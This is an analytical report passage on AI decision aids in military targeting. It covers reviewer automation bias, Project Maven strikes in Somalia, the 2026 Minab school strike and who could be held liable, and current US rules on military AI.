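Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more of these errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. This is a problem for armies because they may scrutinize a better program less. The West Point advice was wrong about half the time, so participants had more reason to stay alert than an analyst whose program has been right all week.

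### Refusing good advice

People can also reject advice they should have taken, which researchers call algorithm aversion. By Kahn and colleagues' measure, it was far more common than automation bias in both groups, at about 45 per cent. But they counted every round in which a participant kept the first answer after correct AI advice, so a cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft and kept that answer when the AI gave the same one would count as averse to algorithms.

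By a rough calculation, such cases must make up much of the total. The advice was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or about 258. Cadets kept their first answer in 229 of these, which is more than eight in ten. If they had been rejecting the advice each time, more than eight in ten of their first answers would have been wrong, but they got 77 per cent right. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. The experiment therefore gives no usable estimate of how often cadets refuse good advice, and does not show that refusing it is the more common mistake.

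The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 shows how deadly the mistake can be. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the airliner climbing and sending a code that civil aircraft use. Crew members told the captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. He approved the missile launch about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

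Aegis displayed correct data, but the crew had to work out what the aircraft was. Kahn and colleagues therefore overstate the system's role when they say that it correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. Still, the captain could have avoided the attack by relying on the machine's altitude reading instead of what people were telling him. His approval was not informed, even though the correct altitude was on a screen in the same room.

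Refusing a program's output is not always the cautious choice. If a program marks a building as a probable clinic and the commander overrules it, the human judgement puts the patients in danger. A rule that requires a second look only when the program recommends an attack would miss this case. The commander should need at least as good a reason to override a warning as to accept a target.

### How many wrong recommendations get through

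Suppose a program produces 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and one reviewer has to approve or reject each one. The reviewer has an 80 per cent chance of catching a wrong recommendation if they check it properly, and approves anything left unchecked.

| What happens | Wrong recommendations caught | Wrong recommendations approved |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer checks nothing | 0 | 50 |
| The reviewer checks one in ten, at random | 4 | 46 |
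| The reviewer checks the 100 that look riskiest, which include 30 of the wrong ones | 24 | 26 |
| The reviewer checks all of them | 40 | 10 |
| A second reviewer also checks everything the first approved, and catches errors independently | 48 | 2 |

In the second row, the reviewer checks 100 recommendations, which include five wrong ones on average. The reviewer catches four and misses one. Another 45 are among the 900 that nobody checked, so 46 get through, compared with 50 without any checking. Yet the record would show that a human approved every attack, just as it would if the reviewer had checked all 1,000 and let ten through.

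Random checks are more useful for judging the whole list than for removing individual errors. If a checker who catches 80 per cent of errors finds four in a random sample of 100, that suggests about five in every 100 recommendations on the list are wrong. A commander who knew this could stop the whole list and send it back. A headquarters that only deletes the four bad targets and attacks the rest ignores the likely errors among the targets it did not check.

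The last row depends heavily on the second reviewer noticing different things from the first. If neither reviewer knows what a converted clinic looks like from above, the second review may catch nothing, and ten wrong recommendations still get through.

The 80 per cent may also change when the program improves. Suppose a new version halves the number of errors from 50 to 25, and the reviewer, seeing fewer mistakes, relaxes and catches only 60 per cent of them. Ten still get through, so the army hits as many wrong buildings as before. To notice this, it has to test the reviewer as well as the program, for example by including deliberately wrong recommendations in exercises.

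Strict review can also lose real targets. If the reviewer who checks everything wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the 950 correct recommendations, the army loses about 48. Staff who want more targets will see those rejections every day, while the 40 buildings the reviewer rightly spared will seldom come up again. A commander who wants the checks to last has to keep track of both numbers.

### The September 2026 hearing

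The witnesses in Oliverio's report warned Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. They most likely did so at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House of Representatives body, which announced the hearing in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The notice lists AI decision aids among its subjects and says that experts disagree about whether existing legal mechanisms are sufficient.

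The five listed witnesses were Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, and Joe Chapa of the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the armed forces or a company that sells them software. The commission also put the +972 report on Lavender into the record.

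The arithmetic above supports the warning. Human approval can still be useful, since a reviewer who checks every recommendation can remove most of the errors. But an army that offers approval as its safeguard should be able to say how many recommendations its reviewers check and how many wrong ones they catch.

### Maven's first years in Somalia

Two months later, Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study of US strikes in Somalia, where the military had begun using an AI decision aid. The aid, Project Maven's image-recognition software, came into use at Baledogle airbase in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Airwars compared the two years before that date with the two years after.

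Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the version that appeared in The Intercept, relays the figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the additional deaths came with the increase in strikes. The earlier strikes killed an average of at least 0.39 civilians each, and the later ones at least 0.52. At the earlier rate, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than in the first period. The higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19 of the 54 additional deaths.

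Chance could explain the difference in the last row. Only about nine of the 64 earlier strikes, or one in seven, harmed civilians. If four more had, the share would have been about one in five in both periods.

The rise also has other explanations. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump had designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. This removed a rule that required near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. The White House would not confirm or deny the change. According to Bot Mutiny, the administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

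The looser rules came about nine months before Maven, so part of the "before" period already fell under them. Monthly figures could help separate the effects of the rules from those of the software. If strikes and deaths rose in the spring of 2017 and then stayed level through the following winter, the rules would be the more likely cause. But the rules and the software may also have increased strikes together. One of Maven's aims was to find more targets, and an army that finds more targets and lets lower-ranking officers approve them is likely to carry out more strikes.

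The casualty counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, its running record since 2007, puts civilian deaths at 91 to 167, counting only reports that it rates as fair or that US forces have confirmed. US forces have confirmed five deaths. The new study's minimum counts for its two periods add up to 104, more than Airwars' minimum of 91 for the entire campaign, so the study probably includes some weaker reports. This would affect the comparison most if the quality of reporting changed between the two periods.

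Airwars could not compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, mainly because the US military keeps secret which strikes used it. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that conclusion, but they do not show that Maven caused the additional deaths, and they cannot rule out that the later strikes would have killed even more people without it. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, a claim the Defense Department could test with records it already holds.

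Totals also do not show what the people who approved the strikes knew. Shabibi's account of one attack, in the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019, comes closer to showing this. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most of their sensors were pointed at it. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

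A survivor named Barakat later told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that they were civilians harmed by mistake and never released the results of a second review.

The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander had to decide whether the people in it were a threat while a raid was under way three hundred metres from the road. To tell whether that approval was informed, an investigator would need to know what else the commander had seen of the vehicle, how long there was to look, and whether letting it drive on seemed possible.

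## The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh, a girls' primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab, while classes were in session. An intelligence database still listed the building as part of a naval base, and nobody corrected the entry before commanders approved the attack. Journalists and investigators have since reconstructed much of how the entry led to the strike, so it offers a real case for examining who advised, who decided and who has been held accountable.

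### What happened that morning

According to Amnesty International, US officials said strikes across Iran began at 9.45 local time, and the provincial governor said the school was struck an hour later. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March 2026, puts the strike between 10.00 and 10.45 and estimates that 170 to 264 pupils were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. In its account, three missiles hit the compound. After the first, the principal moved pupils into an interior prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. AP (2026), which reconstructed the attack in July, referred only to "at least one" US missile.

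The weapon was almost certainly American. Munitions experts judged that fragments matched a Tomahawk cruise missile, and a video showed a Tomahawk hitting the naval facility next door on the same day. The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. KTNV reported that President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain, and then said he would accept the result of the military's investigation. Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN) that in July Trump suggested, without offering evidence, that images of the missile fragments could be "AI generated".

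The number of dead is less certain. Iranian state media counted 182 dead, 168 of them children and 14 adults. Just Security gave a figure of at least 165 pupils, teachers and parents. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), a short notice of a Bloomberg report on the US investigation, gives more than 150 dead, including 123 children. That is 45 fewer children than state media counted, but at least twice as many adults. Outsiders have found the toll hard to check, partly because Iran shut down the internet and Amnesty could not speak directly to witnesses or families.

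### The investigations

Three unnamed sources told CNN that, within a week, the first two stages of the military's usual battle damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had reached the same conclusion and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. A formal investigation followed. According to Michigan Public (2026), it was to include interviews with everyone involved, from planners and commanders to the people who carried out the strike.

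A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a first report to the command in April. On 19 May the command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress called for the findings on 13 July. On 24 July Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask who still had to sign off on the report. Neither Kaine nor Cohen mentions the military disciplining anyone by then. Bloomberg described the internal findings in September. That month, the US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

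Cohen's sources and a US official also disagree about why the third stage of the damage assessment was skipped. In that stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. The sources said that skipping it after such a prominent strike was unprecedented. They thought leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a third-stage DIA assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted the president's claims. The agency's director later lost his job. The official said the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because the case needed to be reviewed by a body that had no part in the strike.

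The official has a point, because the DIA supplied the wrong entry and would have been reviewing its own work. But the finished report went to Central Command, whose officers had planned and approved the strike, and the command kept it. If the DIA was left out to keep the review independent, that was also a reason to send the report somewhere else.

The military had also cut the staff whose job was to prevent and study such mistakes. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Defense Department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. Officials told the publication that leaders would not let the remaining nine investigate Minab. A full staff might not have found the wrong entry before the war, but it could have studied the strike afterwards as a group that had not approved it.

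### From naval base to target list

The school building was once part of a base run by the navy of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to Just Security, it was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that an inner wall went up between February and September 2016. Even by the latest of these dates, the school had been separate from the base for more than nine years when it was struck. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, and the school had been online for years.

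The DIA's entry still labelled the building as part of the base. According to Just Security, Central Command officers used the entry to produce coordinates for the strike without checking it against current images. An early CNN report, carried by KSL as *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, described the intended target as a nearby Revolutionary Guard facility. According to later accounts, the school itself was on the target list. If these accounts are right, the missile hit its intended target, and the mistake was entirely in the information.

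#### The analyst's note

In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Commanders never received the note. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database, and Kaine writes that they kept revalidating it as a legitimate target.

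The analyst gave correct advice, but it never reached anyone with the authority to act on it. The advice was in a note in a separate tool, so it could not influence the decision, which other people made in another system. Investigators found the note after the attack.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the images used were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, roughly three years after the wall went up and the same year the analyst noticed the change. Someone who looked closely at those images should still have seen a walled-off building with its own entrance, so their age does not fully explain the failure. More recent images would have helped, but the reviewers also had to look for signs that the building's use had changed.

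The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years late. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies. Central Command therefore had good reason to distrust old entries even without a specific warning about Minab.

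#### The bypassed warnings

In July CNN cited three sources who said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases and approved strikes, including the one on the school. The warnings were that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders went ahead for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts appeared in the platform the military uses to develop targets and called for officers to re-verify the intelligence. According to Common Dreams, senior officials received these messages shortly before the attack.

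All of this comes from unnamed sources, and the military has not published the alerts. Their exact wording matters because an alert reading "many entries for Iran are out of date" would have given a commander quite different information from one reading "nobody has checked this building since 2019".

#### Vetting and approval

Vetting by the intelligence agencies is optional, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for vetting. Even if it did, the request might have gone to the DIA, which could have repeated its own label without examining the building again, and then the vetting would not have helped.

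| Point in the chain | Who advised | Who decided | What the next person could have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database entry | The DIA | Nobody had yet decided to attack | How old the entry was, and what recent images showed |
| Note of 2019 | One analyst | Nobody with authority saw it | Nothing, without opening the separate tool |
| Later reviews | The analysts who reviewed the site | Whoever revalidated the target | That the building had its own wall and entrance |
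| Alerts | The target-development platform, or the people who wrote the alerts | Senior commanders, who reportedly went ahead | That the data was old, but perhaps not that the building was a school |
| Vetting | Intelligence agencies, if anyone asked them | The commander, who could ask for it | Whether anyone had checked the building again |
| Approval | Central Command's targeting officers and lawyers | The commander with authority over the strike | Whether a recent image supported the coordinates |

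Formally, advice and decision were separate throughout. The DIA could not order an attack, and the commanders did not have to accept its label. They also had more freedom to refuse than the brigade commander who had twenty minutes at the river. The building was a fixed target, and the United States and Israel chose the day the war began, so Central Command could have spread its checks over the preceding weeks.

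### The part AI played

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign who blamed humans for the strike. A week later, in March, Just Security reported that investigators were considering an AI-assisted targeting system as a possible cause, although officials called this unlikely. Six months later, according to Vedomosti, Bloomberg reported that the internal investigation had attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, late updates of satellite images, and excessive trust in AI.

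These accounts can be reconciled. The building was labeled when it belonged to the base, which it no longer did by 2016. Project Maven began in 2017, so it cannot have created the error. But people can still rely too much on a program that repeats somebody else's mistake. Just Security suggested in March that software might have "laundered" the old label into the list of strikes by making it look like the product of fresh analysis.

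"Excessive trust in AI" could describe several different failures. Officers may have assumed that a program with so many sources would detect any conflict between them. They may have treated its ranking of the target as a sign that someone had checked it. Or their superiors may have given analysts less time because they expected the program to find the errors. In the first two cases, the officers who used the program are the obvious people to question. The third would require asking why their superiors thought the program could replace the analysts' time.

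Air Force Times cites Defense Department figures, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad conditions. Human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time. These figures are old, and they measure object recognition. A program can recognise every building in a picture and still take the wrong use for one of them from a database.

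*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports former officials' view that AI systems in the war had largely worked as programmed and that the humans behind them may have been unable to keep up. That could be true of Minab too, but it is a weak defence. If the program was supposed to present the database entry and did so, somebody had decided to use the program without a reliable check on the entry's age. Steven Feldstein, who had testified at the September hearing on military AI, told Newsweek that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

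Software could also have caught the mistake. Some targeting experts want a program that automatically compares targeting data with public services such as Google Maps and sends anomalies to a person. According to The Yeshiva World, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures since the strike and now uses more AI to verify intelligence. Adding AI is a reasonable response to too much trust in AI if the new check uses information that the first program did not have.

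### Who could be liable

The table below shows how the grounds of criminal liability apply to each role, assuming that the press reports are accurate and that nobody in the chain knew the building was a school when they approved or carried out the attack.

| Role | Ordering or taking part in a war crime | Command responsibility | Dereliction of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who wrote the 2019 note | No | No | Unlikely, unless a rule required the analyst to report it elsewhere |
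| People who kept or revalidated the entry | No, without intent or knowledge | Only for crimes by people under their own effective control | Possible for service members who had a duty to check its age |
| Central Command targeting officers | No, without intent or knowledge | Only for crimes by people under their own effective control | Possible, for using old data without checking it |
| Lawyers who reviewed the target | No, without intent or knowledge | No, unless they controlled others who committed a crime | Possible, if their duties included asking how old the evidence was |
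| Commanders who approved the strike | Arguable if recklessness is enough, unlikely at the ICC | Only if a subordinate committed a crime | Strongest case, if they bypassed a warning they had a duty to act on |
| Crew that fired the missile | No, if they knew only the coordinates | No | Unlikely |
| Makers of the software | No, without intent or knowledge | No, because they did not control the forces | No, because civilian contractors are normally outside the code |

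The military code does not normally apply to civilian analysts at the DIA, although the agency could dismiss them. An inquiry could therefore find that a service member and a civilian made the same mistake with the same entry, but that only the service member could face a court-martial.

Under command accountability, the commander who approved the strike answers for the approval, Cooper answers for the command's procedures, and the head of the DIA answers for the agency's data. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, criticized the command rather than one analyst or program, telling the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

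### How the warnings change the legal result

Just Security published its analysis before the reported warnings became public. It considered the strike hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, because the data was years old, the building was fixed, and the school was visible in unclassified images. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had said much the same two weeks earlier. But on the facts known in March, nobody in the chain appeared to have known about the school, so Just Security thought a war crimes conviction under the Rome Statute unlikely and a court-martial for dereliction more realistic.

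The analysis is wrong that a military commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. That test applies to non-military superiors, whereas military commanders can also be liable if they should have known. The case against the commanders still fails, because command responsibility also requires a crime by a subordinate, and officers who sincerely believed they were targeting a naval building did not commit the crime of intentionally attacking civilians.

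CNN's July report shifts attention from what subordinates did to what the commanders knew. Its effect on the legal result depends on what the warning contained.

| What the commander had been told | Likely state of mind | Probable legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the age of the data | Careless at most | A breach of the duty to verify, and perhaps dereliction through neglect |
| Many entries for Iran were out of date | Knowingly accepted a general risk | An argument for recklessness and for wilful dereliction |
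| The entry for this building was out of date | Knowingly accepted a risk about this building | A much stronger argument for both |
| The building now appeared to be a school | Knew, or nearly knew, that the target was civilian | A possible case of intentionally attacking civilians |

The reported warnings fit the second or third row. The 2019 note fits the fourth, but the Los Angeles Times reported that it never reached the commanders. A prosecutor could not combine an analyst's knowledge of the changed building with a commander's knowledge of the old data and treat the result as one person's state of mind.

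In the second and third rows, the choice of court matters because the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness and the ICC generally does not. An American court-martial could convict a commander of dereliction for neglect alone. Proof that the commander wilfully ignored a warning would greatly increase the moral blame but add only six months to the maximum sentence for a dereliction that caused deaths.

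The commanders could argue that they had to strike quickly, before Iran moved or fired its missiles. That may justify a hurried attack on a launcher, but it does little to justify one on a fixed building listed in a database. A better defence would be that the system attached warnings to so many entries that officers had learned to ignore them. If so, an individual officer is less to blame, but only because the command had let its warnings become ineffective.

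Hegseth gave a different justification in March, alleging that schools in Iran were being used to launch attacks. His claim does not fit what investigators found. Military use can make a school a lawful target, but the officers who approved this target believed it was a naval building, so they did not approve it on that basis.

#### The UN mission and later analyses

On 17 September a UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the attack on the school was indiscriminate and resulted from a reckless failure to verify the target. It also found that a strike the same day on a sports complex in Lamerd was disproportionate. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, reads the report as concluding that the United States committed war crimes, but thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. Yeung (2026), in *Deadly US strike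 on Iran school may have been a war crime*, reported for CNN that the strikes "may have been" war crimes. The difference in certainty matters because finding a breach of the law does not prove what any particular officer intended.

Calling the strike "indiscriminate" also requires an argument. The word usually describes an attack not directed at a specific military target, such as shelling a whole town. At Minab, the military seems to have hit the building it chose. To call that indiscriminate, the mission has to treat choosing a target without a serious check as a failure to direct the attack at a military target. Amnesty International (2026) used similar language in a conditional finding in March. If the reported warnings are genuine, the argument is considerably stronger now than it was then, because the people who chose the target knew that the information might be wrong.

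In November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, by the legal scholars Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), examined whether the available evidence showed a violation of humanitarian law. The next day, *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (Amann and Dannenbaum 2026) addressed US accountability. It makes sense to separate these questions because a state can be responsible for a failure to verify even if no prosecutor can prove which officer knew what.

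In *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, published two days before the UN report, Charlie Trumbull (2026) doubts that the law can give the public the clarity it wants immediately after an attack kills civilians. The Minab strike supports this argument on individual guilt. A careful lawyer had good reason to see a negligent mistake in March and to suspect recklessness in July, although the law had not changed. The breach of the duty to verify was much clearer from the start because the images of the school were public.

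### If human analysts had made the recommendation

Human analysts were largely responsible for the error. They classified the building, reviewed it and left the entry unchanged. Just Security points out that in 1999, long before Maven, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after reportedly relying on an outdated map. Removing AI from the process at Minab would have left the database uncorrected and the note unread.

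The military might not have had a strong human staff to replace the AI system. Shanahan said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. A tired, understaffed team might also have copied the old entry, although it would probably have produced fewer targets for the first day.

The commander's legal position would be almost the same whether an officer or a program recommended the target. If the commander approved it without checking a warning, the charge would be the same. The main difference would be who has to explain the recommendation. A targeting officer who recommended the school could have to explain which images they used, when they last looked at them and why they trusted the label. A service member who neglected a duty to check could face a court-martial. If a program made the recommendation,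 investigators would have to question the people who chose it, connected it to the database and decided what it should check.

The alerts are the hardest part of the case to explain simply as too much trust in machines. If the platform generated them automatically, the commanders may have trusted one piece of software too much while ignoring correct advice from another. The captain of the Vincennes also acted on wrong advice while correct data was available in the same room.

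A staff officer who said in a briefing that the data was seven years old might have been harder to ignore than a message on a screen. The officer could have asked the commander to remove the building from the list, and everyone in the room would have known if the commander refused. But people forget briefings, and junior officers often hesitate to interrupt. An alert can leave better evidence if the system records who saw it, when they dismissed it and what reason they gave. For Minab, such a log could show whether the commanders dismissed a warning about this building or a general message about thousands of entries.

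## Rules now in force

The officers who approved the strike on the Minab school had a legal duty to verify the target, whether an analyst or a program had recommended it. Governments have also adopted rules specifically for military AI, the most detailed of which concern weapons. The rules that cover AI decision aids mostly keep a human responsible in general terms, without specifying what that person must check before accepting a recommendation.

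### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main US rule on weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It took effect on 25 January 2023, replaced the 2012 version, and binds the whole department, including commanders in the field. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

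The directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". The same image-recognition program can therefore be covered or exempt, depending on where the department installs it.

| Where the program is | How the directive treats it | What the directive requires |
|---|---|---|
| In a munition that finds and attacks a tank without further human action | Autonomous weapon system | Testing, training and, with some exceptions, approval by three senior officials before development and again before use |
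| In a gun's sights, pointing out possible tanks to a gunner who selects one | Semi-autonomous weapon system | Testing, training and a display that operators can readily understand, but no senior approval |
| On a headquarters screen, marking a warehouse that an officer may order the guns to shell | Probably not a weapon system | Nothing |

The last row is only probable because the directive uses the department dictionary's definition of a weapon system, which includes equipment related to the weapon. A lawyer could argue that this covers Maven, since users can order strikes in it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the department update its definition to include targeting software, which suggests that the present wording does not clearly include it. A program that drafts plans for a headquarters is even less closely related to a weapon.

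If the department treated targeting software as a semi-autonomous weapon, the software would still not need senior approval, but its users would be entitled to data sources they could audit and explain. At Minab, that entitlement could have been a reason to insist that the screen show the age of the DIA's entry. The department would also have to test the software under realistic conditions and watch for changes that would require new tests.

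Even then, the directive would not settle how carefully an officer has to check a target. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets that an operator has selected, and the directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement. If a program identifies a warehouse as a target and an officer accepts it after two seconds, it is debatable whether the officer or the program selected the target.

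Decision aids come under the US Defense Department's AI Ethical Principles, which the defense secretary adopted in February 2020 for military AI in general. Under the first principle, personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care "while remaining responsible for the development, deployment, and use of AI capabilities". That responsibility covers the testers and the office that chose the program as well as the commander. But the principle does not assign particular mistakes to particular people, so an inquiry would have to find out who was supposed to check what. Other strategy documents are equally general. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* summarises them as leaving responsibility for decisions with military leaders and authorised personnel.

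### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the name his department now uses. It is a memorandum to the department's leaders and senior commanders, so it binds them, but a later secretary can withdraw it. One of the strategy's seven main projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for "decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

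Each project has a single leader who is accountable for delivering the software and must show progress every month. The strategy does not address who is accountable when the software gives a commander bad advice.

A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly under the department's research chief and can waive "non-statutory requirements", those not set by an act of Congress. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the board can also take obstacles to the deputy secretary. It cannot waive the military code's article on dereliction of duty, because Congress enacted it. Many testing rules come only from department policy, and the strategy lists testing and certification among possible "blockers".

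A waiver could therefore change what a commander can reasonably rely on. Suppose the board lets a program into service without testing it on snow-covered farms, and a brigade uses it in Norway. The commander remains accountable for the brigade's attacks but may not know about the waiver. The strategy does not require the board to tell the units that receive the software what it has waived.

The department's chief digital and AI officer must also arrange a delivery schedule with suppliers that "enables" the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of their public release. Future contracts will depend heavily on meeting this schedule. The rule does not order every headquarters to switch, so its wording is slightly weaker than Kane and Chaudhry's description of it as a requirement to adopt models within that time.

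Thirty days is a short time to learn when to distrust a model. If a headquarters checked ten of a program's marks every day, it would have 300 results after 30 days. If 15 of those marks were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 3 and 8 per cent. By then, the supplier might be about to replace the model.

The strategy openly accepts risks of this kind, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system does what people intend. There is a case for this, because a late system cannot help soldiers who are already fighting, and old software makes mistakes too. The department could judge the trade-off better if it also counted the mistakes. The strategy calls for figures on deployment speed, use and effect on the mission, but not specifically on how many wrong recommendations people catch.

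It also makes comparing staffs with and without AI software harder, because the department will review the funding of exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI. The comparison would be useful because the wargames described earlier did not show how well a staff without the software would have done. Organisers can still make it by giving the software to one team but not another in the same exercise.

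The strategy required first demonstrations of the seven projects within six months, a deadline that fell in July. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed the deadline and has made no public statement on the projects' status.

### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, covers AI throughout the defence and intelligence agencies, including decision aids. It binds those agencies but gives nobody a right to sue. It defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals", so on that wording a program cannot be part of it.

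The memorandum also states that commanders and heads of agencies "shall remain responsible and accountable" for meeting "these obligations", which in context concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the constitutional rights of Americans. This provision does not cover a wrong recommendation to strike a building in Iran, for which the commander's accountability still comes from the ordinary rules of command.

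On assurance, the memorandum requires agencies to make sure that their AI is reliable and controllable. Kane and Chaudhry object that it does not name an office to do this. It names none to check individual systems, but it does give the defense secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard testing methods. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute a one-month deployment rule to the memorandum, but the 30-day deadline is in the January strategy, not the memorandum.

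Agencies must also ensure that no supplier can disable an AI system or change it substantially without the government's knowledge and approval. This could protect commanders from unannounced changes in a model's behaviour, but only if whoever approves a change tells the headquarters using the model.

The memorandum gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. It is unclear whether the department has since issued one, and the January 2023 version is the latest known text. An update could bring targeting software under the directive by changing one definition, but the memorandum does not call for this.

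It also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the accompanying guidance. That guidance had prohibited agencies from removing people from actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to use nuclear weapons. Unusually, it protected a human role in advising the president as well as in carrying out the decision.

### What Congress has enacted

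Congress wrote a narrower protection into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which made it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The policy applies to carrying out a decision, so it would not stop a program from writing the assessment that the president reads before deciding.

The latest authorisation act, for fiscal year 2026, became law in December 2025. It requires a team within the department to develop a common framework for assessing AI models, and department officials must answer to Congress for that work. The act's main AI provisions set no general rule for how a commander must check a recommendation. The bipartisan bill on verifying targets with a non-AI source would add one if Congress passes it.

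### Manuals and AI officers

A military manual can turn a principle into a routine, for example by stating which officer must check a program's marks and when. Manuals guide commanders and staffs but usually leave room for judgement, and departing from one is not automatically an offence.

The joint targeting doctrine of April 2026 is the clearest case of a US manual revised for AI. Amoussou reports that an official on the Joint Staff told Bloomberg the revision took several years and drew on lessons from operations. The department has not published the doctrine, so outsiders cannot tell whether a board member who validates a target must now know which parts of the file a program produced.

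The Air Force reissued its own targeting manual on 1 May. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) summarizes the changes, which include 50 revised definitions, requirements on reducing civilian harm, and a clearer account of how targets move through the planning of air missions. It does not mention AI among them, although it lists AI as a change to the manual on weapons of mass destruction. The targeting manual may still contain some material on AI, because it takes its new definitions from joint doctrine.

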